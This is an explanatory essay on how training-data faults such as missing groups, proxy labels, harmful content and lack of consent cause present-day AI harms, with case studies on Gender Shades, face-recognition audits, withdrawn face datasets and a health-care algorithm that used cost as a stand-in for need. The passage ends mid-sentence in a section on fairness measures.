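# Dataset Construction, Documentation and Curation as Ways to Reduce Present-Day AI Harms

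## What training data is and how it can cause harm

Training data is the set of examples a machine-learning system learns from. A spam filter is trained on emails that people have marked as spam or as wanted, a face-recognition system on photographs of faces, and a chatbot mostly on text that its developers copied from the web. Faults in the examples can pass into the finished system, and researchers have traced several harms that AI systems already cause, including discrimination, abuse imagery and loss of privacy, to datasets. Some researchers, companies and legislators have tried to reduce these harms by changing what goes into a dataset, publishing a description of it, or cleaning it after collection.

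### How a model learns from examples

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm runs examples through the model and, when the model makes a mistake, adjusts the weights to improve its performance (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). In the simplest case, each example has an input x, such as a photograph, and a label y, such as "smiling" or "not smiling". *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) describes this kind of training as a search for the function f that makes the average of J(f(x), y) as small as possible over the training examples, where J is a penalty for a wrong answer. Language models need no hand-written labels for most of their training, because the next word of the text serves as the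 right answer.

Because that formula averages the penalty over all examples, a group with few examples has little effect on the result. A model can therefore reach a low average penalty and still be unreliable for that group. Suresh and Guttag point out that this can happen even when the sample mirrors the population exactly. If a group makes up 5% of the population, it also makes up 5% of such a sample, which may be too few examples.

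Developers check a model on test data, which are examples they set aside before training and use only after the model is finished. They keep these examples separate because a model can do well on its training examples but poorly on new ones. Test data can also have the same gaps as training data, which makes the gaps hard to detect. Suppose 95% of the test photographs show people from one group, and the model is right 99% of the time for that group but 60% of the time for everyone else. The overall score is about 97%, and nobody who reads only that figure will notice the failure.

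Developers train large general-purpose models in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, they feed a model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio. Bengio and colleagues estimate that this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Fine-tuning is further training of that model on a smaller, chosen dataset. For example, a hospital supplier might fine-tune a general model on radiological images. A person can read much of a small fine-tuning set, but a pretraining set is too large for anyone to read. Many products may also rely on the same pretraining data, so Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* that governing a widely used dataset may be more effective than dealing with each model's harms separately.

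### Four routes from data to harm

Suresh and Guttag argue that "biased data", a common explanation for the failures of AI systems, covers too many different faults to help fix any of them. They give a hypothetical example of two engineers. One builds a smile detector, finds that it misses women's smiles more often than men's, and improves it by collecting many more pictures of women. Her colleague has a model that predicts which job candidates are suitable, and it rates few women highly. He also collects more examples of women, but the model doesn't improve because its labels are ratings that people gave to past candidates, and the new examples carry the same prejudice as the old ones.

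The smile detector failed because people were missing from the data. Similarly, a city that plans its bus routes from a smartphone app's records will serve older residents badly, because fewer of them own smartphones. ImageNet, a set of 1.2 million labelled photographs that researchers have widely used to train and compare image-recognition systems, has the same weakness. About 45% of its pictures come from the United States, compared with 1% from China and 2.1% from India. Suresh and Guttag cite an experiment by Shankar and colleagues, who found that a model trained on ImageNet did worse on categories such as "bridegroom" for photographs from Pakistan or India than for those from North America or Western Europe.

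The hiring model failed because the label recorded the wrong thing. Similarly, if a college wants to admit students who will succeed and trains a model on past students' grades, the model will learn to predict grades. Grades are a proxy label, a recorded quantity that stands in for the one that matters. Proxies are unavoidable, and some do little damage. If a proxy's errors are random, a model with enough data will make nearly the same predictions as one trained on the correct label. Proxies cause harm when their errors fall more heavily on one group. For example, developers of crime-prediction tools use arrests as a proxy for crimes. Where officers patrol minority neighbourhoods more heavily, the same conduct leads to more arrests, and the model assigns higher risk to the people who live there. These errors can also reinforce themselves. If supervisors watch one group of factory workers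 more closely, they will record more of that group's mistakes, and the record will then seem to justify the closer watch.

Data can also contain harmful material. A shop's chatbot that learned from forum threads full of racial abuse may repeat some of it to a customer. *Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2020), a survey of research on datasets, describes several examples of harmful material in image datasets. Crawford and Paglen found millions of pictures of people in ImageNet under offensive labels, including racial slurs. Prabhu and Birhane examined other image datasets that used the same system of categories and found pornographic pictures of women who had not consented to them. Afterwards, a large portion of ImageNet was removed, and another dataset, Tiny Images, was withdrawn. Such a picture harms the woman in it each time someone copies the dataset, whether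 or not anyone trains a model on it. Other material, such as technical knowledge that would help someone make a weapon, causes harm only through what a model trained on it can do for a user.

Lastly, training data can cause harm when it is collected without the subjects' consent. Someone who posts a résumé online to find work may never learn that strangers have copied it into a dataset for training image models. Hong and colleagues estimate that at least 136,000 images of résumés are in CommonPool, a public dataset of 12.8 billion captioned images taken from archived web pages. They also found credit card and passport numbers. People have downloaded CommonPool and its smaller versions more than two million times.

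Website owners can refuse collection of their content through copyright notices, watermarks, terms of service and robots.txt, a file that lists what automated visitors may take. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (Lee and Hong, 2025) examined these signals in CommonPool and found that current collection methods do not fully respect them. Part of the problem is that many sites began to bar AI developers through robots.txt only from 2023, while CommonPool's curators worked from snapshots of the web made between 2014 and 2022.

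Individuals are in a weaker position than website owners because they can ask for removal only if they know that a dataset includes them. Hong and colleagues describe a person who found their own medical records in LAION-5B, an earlier collection of five billion captioned images, and asked for their removal. One of its developers replied that the site hosting the picture was responsible. Some developers build models on carefully chosen sources, as with the Olmo language models, which were trained on the Dolma dataset. But according to *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), most large-scale pretraining still relies on mass-collected material, with little regard for the licences of the original works.

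A single dataset can cause harm in several ways at once. Collecting people's data without their consent differs from the other harms in that the wrong is complete as soon as the data is collected, and a model that later works perfectly for everyone does not undo it.

### Construction, documentation and curation

Dataset construction means deciding whom and what a dataset covers, collecting the examples and labelling them. Dataset documentation is a written record of where a dataset came from, what it contains and what people should use it for. Dataset curation means selecting, filtering, correcting or withdrawing data after collection. Each can help with all four routes to harm, but to very different degrees.

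| Route to harm | Construction | Documentation | Curation |
|---|---|---|---|
| People are missing | Collect examples of them | State who is missing | Rebalance what exists, without adding anyone |
| The label records the wrong thing | Choose a better label | State what the label measures | Correct labels where the true value is available |
| The data contains harmful material | Avoid the sources that hold it | Warn users | Remove what a filter or a reviewer finds |
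| The subjects did not consent | Ask them first | State where the data came from | Delete on request, after the fact |

Dataset construction can have the widest effect because it comes first, but it has to correct the right fault. Suresh and Guttag show why by treating the whole process as a chain of functions. The function s picks a sample from the population, r turns people's real characteristics into recorded inputs, and t turns their real outcomes into labels. Collecting more examples changes s but not t, which is why it didn't help the hiring engineer. He needed a different label, perhaps job performance after hiring, but no such label exists for the candidates the firm turned away.

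Documentation doesn't change the data, so it can reduce harm only if the people deciding whether to use a dataset read it and have a choice. CommonPool's curators wrote in their documentation that sensitive data was very probably present and that they intended the collection for academic research, but they published it under a licence that permits commercial use. Documentation is also often incomplete. Paullada and colleagues cite a review of research using Twitter posts, which found that the researchers described their decisions about data in far too little detail. They also describe an attempt to rebuild ImageNet from the published account of how it was made. The new version had different statistical properties, largely because the two teams used different methods to combine several labellers' judgements into one label.

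Curation is the most direct remedy for harmful material, and often the only one left for a dataset that already exists. The artist Everest Pipkin spent hundreds of hours watching every clip in one video dataset, and Paullada and colleagues consider manual audits like this among the best ways to find a dataset's worst contents. No one can do the same for billions of items, so curators rely on automatic filters, which let some harmful items through and remove some harmless ones. Withdrawing a dataset does not remove the copies others have downloaded or the models they have already trained on it.

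Dataset construction, documentation and curation cannot prevent some harms. An accurate system can still be used harmfully. For example, courts have used risk-assessment tools to help set the length of sentences, although developers built the tools to predict whether a person will commit a future crime. Better records of past crime would not make them suitable for sentencing. Sometimes the objection is to the task itself. Paullada and colleagues discuss a project that tried to infer sexual orientation from photographs of faces, and a competition to reproduce a ranking of students by IQ scores and grades from short texts they had written. They regard both as unjust and scientifically baseless, and a larger or cleaner dataset would only lend them credibility. Accurate data can also reflect past injustice. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, gives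 the example of a credit-scoring model that raises a lender's overall profits but still refuses creditworthy minority applicants, because its training data reflects redlining, the practice of denying loans to whole neighbourhoods. More data from the same lenders would reproduce the pattern, so someone has to decide that the model should depart from it, and by how much.

### Two research communities and four questions

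Most research on datasets and present-day harms comes from a community usually called AI ethics, which studies fairness, accountability and the effects of systems already in use. A second community, AI safety, grew largely out of philosophical work by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky on existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. The boundary is not sharp, and some people use "AI safety" for the prevention of any harm from AI, though *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) notes that definitions of the field often limit it, wholly or mainly, to catastrophic harm from future systems. The two communities work largely apart. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) examined 6,442 conference papers and found that 83.1% of the co-authorship links between researchers stayed inside one community. *Bridging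 the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) used a language model to score 3,555 papers and classed 95.4% of them as not engaging with the tension between the two, partly because many papers address a narrow technical problem and have no reason to raise it. The separation also appears in official work. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, covered only risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and left out bias, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition had covered. Some researchers in the safety community give work on datasets low priority, and some worry that safety work on today's systems makes AI more capable.

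The two positions can be tested only against particular attempts to reduce harm, not against dataset work in general. Assessing an attempt means asking which harm its makers wanted to reduce, what they did to the data, what they measured, and what harm remained. The third question needs the most care, because people can measure the dataset, the model or the effect on someone's life, and an improvement in one does not guarantee an improvement in the next. CommonPool's face-blurring is a small example. Its curators wanted to reduce the exposure of private people's faces, so they ran a face detector over the images and set the download program to blur whatever the detector had found, unless the user switched the blurring off. They found that the detector caught about nine faces in ten, and that models trained on blurred images performed about as well as models trained on the originals. Hong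 and colleagues later estimated that the detector had missed real human faces in at least 100 million images.

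## Gender Shades and the face datasets around it

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial products that label a photographed face as male or female. All three mislabelled darker-skinned women far more often than any other group. Joy Buolamwini had begun the project in 2016 as a master's thesis at MIT, after her own struggles with face-detection software, according to the Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*. Before testing the products, she and Timnit Gebru had to build a new test set, because the existing ones held too few darker-skinned women to show the problem.

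### A test set of parliamentarians

Buolamwini and Gebru began by labelling the skin type of each person in two existing test sets. IJB-A, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released in 2015, contained 500 public figures and was meant to be geographically diverse, but 79.6% of them had lighter skin. Darker-skinned women made up 4.4%, or 22 people. In Adience, a 2014 set for testing gender classification, 86.2% of people had lighter skin.

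Face datasets are skewed partly because many collectors run a face detector over a large set of photographs and keep whatever it finds, so groups that the detector tends to miss are underrepresented. Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a set of news photographs long used as the standard test for face recognition, was an estimated 77.5% male and 83.5% White. One team reported 97.35% accuracy on LFW without breaking the figure down by race or gender.

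Buolamwini and Gebru built their own dataset, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament. The members were public figures with known identities, and their governments had posted the portraits under permissive licences. To get enough women, they picked countries with high shares of women in parliament. They used Rwanda, which had the highest share in the world, Senegal and South Africa for darker skin, and Iceland, Finland and Sweden for lighter skin.

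Gender Shades recorded skin type instead of race, because skin colour varies widely within a racial category and the categories themselves differ between countries. Three people labelled each portrait on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale that dermatologists use, and a dermatologist made the final decision. The researchers counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker, so that an error of one step on the scale would matter less. They used only two gender labels because the products they tested did, and acknowledged that this leaves out transgender people. Darker women made up 21.3% of the finished set, darker men 25.0%, lighter women 23.3% and lighter men 30.3%.

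In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese company. The table gives the percentage of faces that each product mislabelled.

| Product | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

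### How a good average hides a bad rate

The figure for everyone is an average of the four group rates, with each rate weighted by that group's share of the test set. For Microsoft:

0.213 × 20.8 + 0.250 × 6.0 + 0.233 × 1.7 + 0.303 × 0.0 ≈ 6.3

Darker women were about a fifth of the people and accounted for about 70% of the errors. Now put the same four error rates into a test set with IJB-A's mix of people, which was 4.4% darker women, 16.0% darker men, 20.2% lighter women and 59.4% lighter men:

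0.044 × 20.8 + 0.160 × 6.0 + 0.202 × 1.7 + 0.594 × 0.0 ≈ 2.2

With IJB-A's mix of people, the same product would appear to be right almost 98% of the time, even though it would still be wrong about one darker woman in five. Changing only the mix of people cuts the apparent error rate by almost two thirds. The product's real score on IJB-A would probably be different, since those photographs are less carefully posed than parliamentary portraits.

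If a group makes up a share p of the test set and the overall error rate is E, the group's own error rate can be as high as E/p. An overall error rate of 2% could therefore mean an error rate of up to 45% for darker women on IJB-A, but no more than about 9% on the parliamentary set. Reporting each group's error rate separately avoids this uncertainty, but only if the groups are large enough. In a group of 22 people, a single mistake changes the rate by 4.5 percentage points.

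Separate figures for women and for darker-skinned people would also have understated the problem. Microsoft's error rate was 10.7% for all women and 12.9% for all darker faces, and the rate for darker women was well above both. Face++ did slightly better on darker men than on lighter men, so skin colour alone doesn't explain the pattern.

Poor photo quality was another possible explanation. Camera makers often set default exposure to suit lighter skin, and the portraits from Rwanda and Senegal varied more in pose and lighting than the others. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the analysis on the 437 South Africans, who included both lighter and darker people and whose portraits were consistent and high-resolution. In this group, Microsoft mislabelled no men or lighter women but 23.8% of darker women. Face++ mislabelled 36.0% of darker women and IBM 33.1%. This is good evidence that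 photo quality was not the main cause, although the group included only about 27 lighter women.

The study could not establish why the products failed, because none of the companies disclosed its training data. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that darker skin may be correlated with facial shapes or gender presentations that were rare in that data. This is plausible, and it would mean the failures came from people missing from the dataset, but tests on the parliamentary portraits can show only that the failures happened.

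### What the companies did next

The researchers sent their findings to the three companies in December 2017 and named them publicly in February 2018, when the *New York Times* also covered the study. IBM released a new version of its product after 66 days, and Microsoft and Face++ released theirs after about six months. For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini tested all three again in August 2018 on the same portraits and added Amazon and Kairos, a small face-recognition firm.

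| Company | Error for darker women, May 2017 (%) | Error for darker women, August 2018 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 4.1 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 17.0 |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4 |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5 |

All three of the original companies also improved overall, by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points, so they did not have to make their products worse for lighter men to improve them for darker women. IBM still had a large gap. It had reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker women, far below the 17.0% in the follow-up audit, because it counted only answers its software gave with more than 99% confidence. Excluding less confident answers also excludes many errors, and in *Gender Shades* IBM's confidence scores had been lowest for darker women.

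Raji and Buolamwini credit much of the improvement to publicity. Naming several competitors at once gave each a reason to fix its product before the others did, and IBM and Microsoft both referred to the study when they announced their updates. In August 2018, Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not named, had error rates much like those of the named companies a year earlier. That fits the explanation, but the comparison covers five companies, and the ones named were not chosen at random. There are also no 2017 figures for Amazon or Kairos, so they may have improved too, from a worse start. Kairos had also responded publicly to the first study, and its error rate for darker women was still 22.5%.

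The companies changed their products after a measurement that was embarrassing and hard to dispute, and they only partly described how. The researchers had not given the portraits to any company before the second test, so the companies did not simply receive better training data. IBM, Microsoft and Kairos all stressed the importance of diverse data, but outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from new photographs and how much from changes to the algorithms. Some of the improvement may also have been narrow, because Buolamwini and Gebru had published enough detail for a company to gather the same portraits itself, and a product that does well on members of parliament may do less well on other people.

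### Face matching

Labelling faces as male or female is a minor use of the technology compared with face recognition, which police forces, border agencies and phone makers use to decide whether two images show the same person. The software gives each pair of images a similarity score and reports a match if the score is above a chosen cutoff. It can fail by missing a true match, which might lock someone out of a phone, or by matching two different people, which might get the wrong person arrested.

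In 2019 NIST published tests of 189 face-recognition algorithms on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people, taken from US government databases. For many algorithms, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white faces. These differences remained after three companies had improved their gender classifiers.

NIST still publishes comparisons in *FRTE Demographics*, whose March 2025 tables list each algorithm's highest and lowest false-match rates across groups defined by region of birth, age and sex. For this test, NIST sets each algorithm's cutoff so that it wrongly matches 3 in every 100,000 pairs overall. Missed matches depend heavily on photo quality, including how well dark skin is lit, but false-match rates differ between groups even when the photographs are excellent. NIST gives under-representation in the training data as one possible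 reason.

Small differences in these rates matter a great deal in a police search because it compares one photograph with a whole gallery. If an algorithm wrongly matches 3 in 100,000 pairs in one group and 30 in 100,000 in another, searching a million people from each group would produce about 30 false matches in the first and 300 in the second. This arithmetic holds only for algorithms that compare the photograph with each gallery image separately, which some do not.

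Accuracy has improved a great deal since 2019. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, error rates in some evaluations have roughly halved every two years, and in good conditions the best systems now make about one error in 1,000 attempts. Gaps between groups remain, and the Federation considers it practical in the near term to reduce but not eliminate them. Better algorithms also help only the people whose police force or employer has bought them. Slides by Patrick Grother of NIST describe large and lasting gains between 2017 and 2026 and list the continued use of old algorithms as a risk.

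### Faces collected with consent

If some of these errors occur because datasets include too few people from certain groups, developers need more photographs of those groups, and the easiest place to get them is the web. After *Gender Shades*, IBM built a dataset called Diversity in Faces to address the gap. IBM took the pictures from Flickr, a photo-sharing site, where people had uploaded them under open licences without knowing they might be used in face-recognition research. The attempt to reduce one harm caused another, because it used people's faces without their consent.

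Sony AI tried to avoid that trade-off with the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), a dataset announced in *Introducing FHIBE* (2025). It contains over 10,000 images of people, according to AIhub's *Interview with Alice Xiang* (2025), which features the project's leader. Nearly 2,000 people from more than 80 countries agreed to appear in it and were paid, according to Engadget's *Sony has a new benchmark for ethical AI*. Hutiri and Hoag explain in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (2025) that it is meant for evaluating fairness and robustness across different people, cameras and surroundings. This should let a tester investigate whether a product fails because of someone's skin or because of the lighting, which Buolamwini and Gebru could only approach by singling out the South African portraits.

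FHIBE shows that a company can assemble a varied set of faces with everyone's consent, but not that the same method can supply training data. MS-Celeb-1M, which many academic researchers have used to train face recognisers, contains ten million images of about 100,000 people. FHIBE has about a thousandth as many images and an average of perhaps 25 people per country, too few to calculate a reliable error rate for any one nationality. A developer could use FHIBE to find a failure and still have no way to gather enough faces with consent to correct it.

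### Whether accuracy makes surveillance worse

Some critics object to the whole effort, arguing that if police use face recognition unjustly, making it work better on the people they watch most will make the injustice more efficient. Raji and Buolamwini themselves warn that narrowing the gaps in accuracy does not reduce the danger of abuse. The American Civil Liberties Union has campaigned for local control over police surveillance, and cities including San Francisco and Oakland have restricted or banned some uses of the technology.

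*Gender Shades* also cites evidence for the objection. An investigation of 100 US police departments found that officers were more likely to stop African Americans and to subject them to face-recognition searches. Even if the software identified everyone correctly, officers would still be searching African Americans more often.

The main reply is that errors protect nobody, because police use inaccurate software anyway and people risk being mistaken for someone else. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail for an assault he did not commit, after software matched him to a grainy picture of a partly hidden face. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when police held her for 11 hours over a carjacking, although the footage showed a suspect who was not pregnant. The Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests of this kind in the United States by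 March 2026, and most of those arrested were Black.

Amazon offered a more general defence when the American Civil Liberties Union tested its software, arguing that society would be worse off if it outlawed technologies because some people might abuse them. Face recognition has uses that few people object to. Police in New Delhi used it to identify almost 3,000 missing children, and travellers and phone owners often choose it for convenience.

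Each side is right about a different harm. Accuracy matters most to people whom the software might confuse with a suspect, but it doesn't help those who object to being searched at all. New York's police made 2,878 arrests with the help of face recognition in their first five years of using it. Even if every match was correct, that wouldn't settle whether the police should have run the searches.

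Evidence of bias can also help people who want restrictions. Civil-rights groups cited *Gender Shades* in their campaigns, and in June 2020, during widespread protests over racial equality, IBM left the face-recognition market, while Microsoft and Amazon stopped selling their products to police, at least for a time. But a company can answer a campaign based on error rates by improving its software, so people who think the searches are wrong in themselves need an argument that would hold even if the software made no errors. The Federation of American Scientists concludes that rules on use matter as much as better technology, and that having a person check the result is not enough, since people often can't correct the software on the hard cases where it fails.

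### What happened to withdrawn face datasets

People who create a dataset can try to stop a harmful use by withdrawing the dataset. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, examined whether this works. They read 946 papers that cited three widely used face and person datasets (LFW, MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC) or datasets and models derived from them.

DukeMTMC consisted of video of people on Duke University's campus, and researchers used it to develop software that follows a person from camera to camera. Microsoft gathered the images in MS-Celeb-1M from the web, and many of the "celebrities" in it were fairly ordinary people. In 2019 investigators reported that companies tied to mass surveillance were using both datasets in research and that the people in them had not consented. The creators took both datasets down in April of that year.

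DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M remained in use after they were withdrawn. Peng and colleagues read a fifth of the papers they had collected on each, and among those published in 2020 they found 73 that used DukeMTMC or its derivatives and 54 that used MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives. This suggests totals of roughly 365 and 270 papers. Some of the researchers may have started before the withdrawal or never heard about it, so the figures don't show that hundreds of teams knowingly ignored it. Still, taking down a website had not stopped people from using the data a year later.

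Derivatives explain most of this. Of the 73 uses of DukeMTMC, 72 were through derived datasets, 63 of them through DukeMTMC-ReID. That dataset contains pictures of individual people, cropped from the original video to test whether software could recognise the same person again. For MS-Celeb-1M, only 11 of the 54 uses were of the original, while 17 were of derived datasets and 26 were of models already trained on it, which would have remained usable even if every copy of the images had been deleted.

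Derived datasets can also create new dangers. Peng and colleagues counted 41 derivatives of the three datasets and judged that 21 enabled a new application that raised ethical concerns. One added face masks to the LFW photographs to help software recognise people who had covered their faces. Three added labels for race or ethnicity. A developer could use such labels to build a system that tracks members of an ethnic minority through surveillance cameras, as Narayanan notes in the CITP Blog's *How the National AI Research Resource can steward the datasets it hosts*. Auditors can also use such labels to measure whether a product fails that minority, as *Gender Shades* did with skin-type labels.

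Licences did little to limit how these datasets were used. Microsoft allowed only non-commercial research with MS-Celeb-1M and prohibited its redistribution. Peng and colleagues found 21 online repositories offering models trained on it. Only three repeated the non-commercial condition, nine had licences that permit commercial use, and nine had no licence. They also found anecdotal evidence in online discussions that companies use such models in products, assuming that a restriction on data does not extend to a model trained on it. LFW had no licence when it appeared in 2007. Its website added a warning in 2019 against using it to judge commercial products, yet Peng and colleagues found four commercial systems that advertised their scores on it.

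The withdrawals were also badly explained. Microsoft told a newspaper that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M because the research challenge was over. One of DukeMTMC's creators apologised in a student newspaper for breaking the university's research-ethics rules, but the dataset's web page disappeared, along with its licence. Neither group told researchers to stop using the data. Tiny Images' creators did, and asked people to delete their copies, but Peng and colleagues did not trace whether anyone complied.

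They recommend that creators keep responsibility for a dataset throughout its life, which they call stewardship. Creators would keep the licence and any withdrawal notice permanently available, approve risky requests one by one, and state whether the conditions extend to derived datasets and trained models. Conferences would ask authors to confirm that no dataset they used had been withdrawn. This would be hard because none of the 38 datasets they examined had a permanent identifier, and in 42 papers they could not tell which version of a dataset was used. Dataset creators told them that the extra work might discourage people from making datasets. The proposals also depend on researchers being willing to follow them, and a surveillance company that already has a copy and does not publish its work has no reason to do so.

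## A health-care algorithm trained on cost instead of need

An algorithm can discriminate against a group even when its predictions are about equally accurate for everyone. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found an example in software that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The software's maker had trained it to predict how much a patient's care would cost, but health systems used the prediction to measure how much care the patient needed.

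### What the algorithm predicted

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use software to pick the patients who would benefit most, assuming these are the patients with the greatest need. Industry estimates suggest such tools score about 200 million people a year. The product in the study covered about 70 million, according to the slides in SCAN Health Plan's *Dissecting algorithmic bias*.

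The software used a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and past costs, to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year. It did not use race. At the hospital in the study, patients in the top 3% of scores qualified for the programme automatically. For patients above the 55th percentile, the hospital asked their doctors to consider enrolment.

The algorithm used cost as a proxy label for need, for good reasons. Insurers record cost carefully, sicker people usually cost more, and the programmes exist partly to save money. Most of the industry made the same choice. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms, it judged them by how well they predicted cost.

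But cost also depends on whether a patient gets care at all. Less is spent on patients who cannot reach treatment, as Kusner and Loftus point out in an essay reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. People with insurance may still lack transport, child care or time off work. Black patients may also trust doctors less, or get worse treatment from them. In one trial, researchers randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a white doctor, and those with a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care.

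Suppose Anna and Brenda both have diabetes, high blood pressure and kidney disease. Anna has paid sick leave and sees several specialists, so her care costs $12,000 a year. Brenda loses wages whenever she sees a doctor, so she skips most appointments and her care costs $7,000. An algorithm that predicts cost from last year's claims will predict about $12,000 for Anna and $7,000 for Brenda, and both predictions will be right. If the programme admits everyone above $10,000, Anna gets a nurse and Brenda doesn't. Carol, who has only two of the three illnesses but whose care costs $11,000, is also admitted. If the label were the number of illnesses, Brenda would rank level with Anna and ahead of Carol.

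### How the researchers measured the gap

The researchers had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015, all of them insured. They also had the algorithm's inputs and scores, which companies rarely let outsiders see. Their test was whether patients with the same score had the same outcome on average:

E[Y | R, W] = E[Y | R, B]

Here R is the risk score, W and B stand for white and Black patients, E is the average, and Y is the outcome of interest. If the two sides differ, the same score means something different for each group.

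Black and white patients with the same risk score had similar health-care costs the following year. At the median score, costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. Black patients were sicker, however, at the same score. At the 97th percentile, where enrolment became automatic, they had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Laboratory tests and blood-pressure readings showed the same pattern, and Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that the gap in blood sugar alone corresponded to a 30% difference in mortality.

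Both results can be true because Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. This gap was not visible in the overall averages, because Black patients cost about 12% more than white patients but had about 58% more chronic conditions.

An audit that compared error rates, as *Gender Shades* did, would therefore have found little wrong. Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, call this "performance-invariant bias", because the model performs equally well for each group and the bias comes from what it was trained to predict. According to *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, cost would also have passed a conventional check of whether it was a valid measure.

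The researchers simulated a selection without the bias to estimate how many people it affected. They swapped healthier white patients just above the cutoff for sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The share of Black patients in the automatic group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

### Changing the label

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the hospital's data. All three used the same method and excluded race, but each predicted a different label. One predicted total cost, one predicted avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest.

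| Label | Black patients in the top group (%) | Share of all patients' costs (%) | Share of all active chronic conditions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1 | 16.5 | 10.5 |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0 | 14.2 | 13.0 |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7 | 12.1 | 14.8 |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those the model selected. It also made the model worse at finding the most expensive people, a drawback for a health system that runs the programme to save money. Evidence that these programmes don't reduce costs overall makes that drawback less important. They mainly prevent the crises that send people to hospital, and spending on primary care and home help goes up.

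The 26.7% share is still far below the 46.5% in the simulation. One likely reason is that the simulation used patients' actual health in the year in question, which no model can know in advance. Even the best available label, a count of diagnosed chronic conditions, will miss some illness in people who rarely get appointments, because a doctor has to see a patient to make a diagnosis.

Human review corrected little of the bias. Doctors made the final decision about most patients, and 19.2% of those who enrolled were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%. If doctors had chosen the patients with the worst predicted health at each score, 26.9% would have been Black.

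After their analysis, the researchers contacted the software's maker, which repeated the test on 3.7 million insured patients nationwide. In that data, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers suggested keeping the model and its inputs but replacing the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. Part of that improvement follows directly from including health in the label, since the test measured health. Still, the maker could remove most of the measured gap without data from new patients or a new algorithm.

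### Why more data would not have helped

Brenda's case shows why collecting more records from Black patients would not have fixed the bias. If the data included a thousand more seriously ill patients like her, whose care costs $7,000, the model would learn their costs more precisely and keep ranking them below Anna. It already predicted costs about as well for Black patients as for white ones, so it did not lack examples. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health". The hiring engineer in Suresh and Guttag's example also made the mistake of trying to fix this kind of problem with more data.

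A developer needs to know which fault a dataset has before trying to correct it. Gulamali and colleagues built a test called AEquity to help identify the fault. It trains a small model on increasing amounts of data from each group and estimates how many examples the model needs to learn that group's patterns. If the patterns among people labelled "high risk" are harder to learn in one group than in another, the label may be selecting different kinds of people in each group.

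They tried it on 1,024 patients from health-care cost data like Obermeyer's, half of them Black and half white. When total cost defined high risk, the estimates for the two groups differed by 0.47 on a logarithmic scale, so one group needed about 1.4 times as many examples as the other. When chronic conditions defined high risk, the difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero. This result, which took about 3% of the available data, supported changing the label.

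For chest X-rays, AEquity recommended collecting more data. Earlier research had found that image classifiers missed disease more often in Black patients, Hispanic patients and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Following the recommendation reduced the gaps between groups by 29% to 96.5%, depending on the diagnosis.

### Which data faults do the most damage

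Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, compared the effects of missing people and wrong labels by deliberately introducing each fault into training data. They used seven datasets common in fairness research, on subjects such as income, reoffending and skin disease. In some runs they removed part or all of a disadvantaged group. In others they changed some or all of that group's positive labels, such as a high income or the presence of a disease, to negative. They then tested each model on unaltered data.

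They mainly report a measure called equal opportunity, the difference between two groups in how often the model recognises a true positive:

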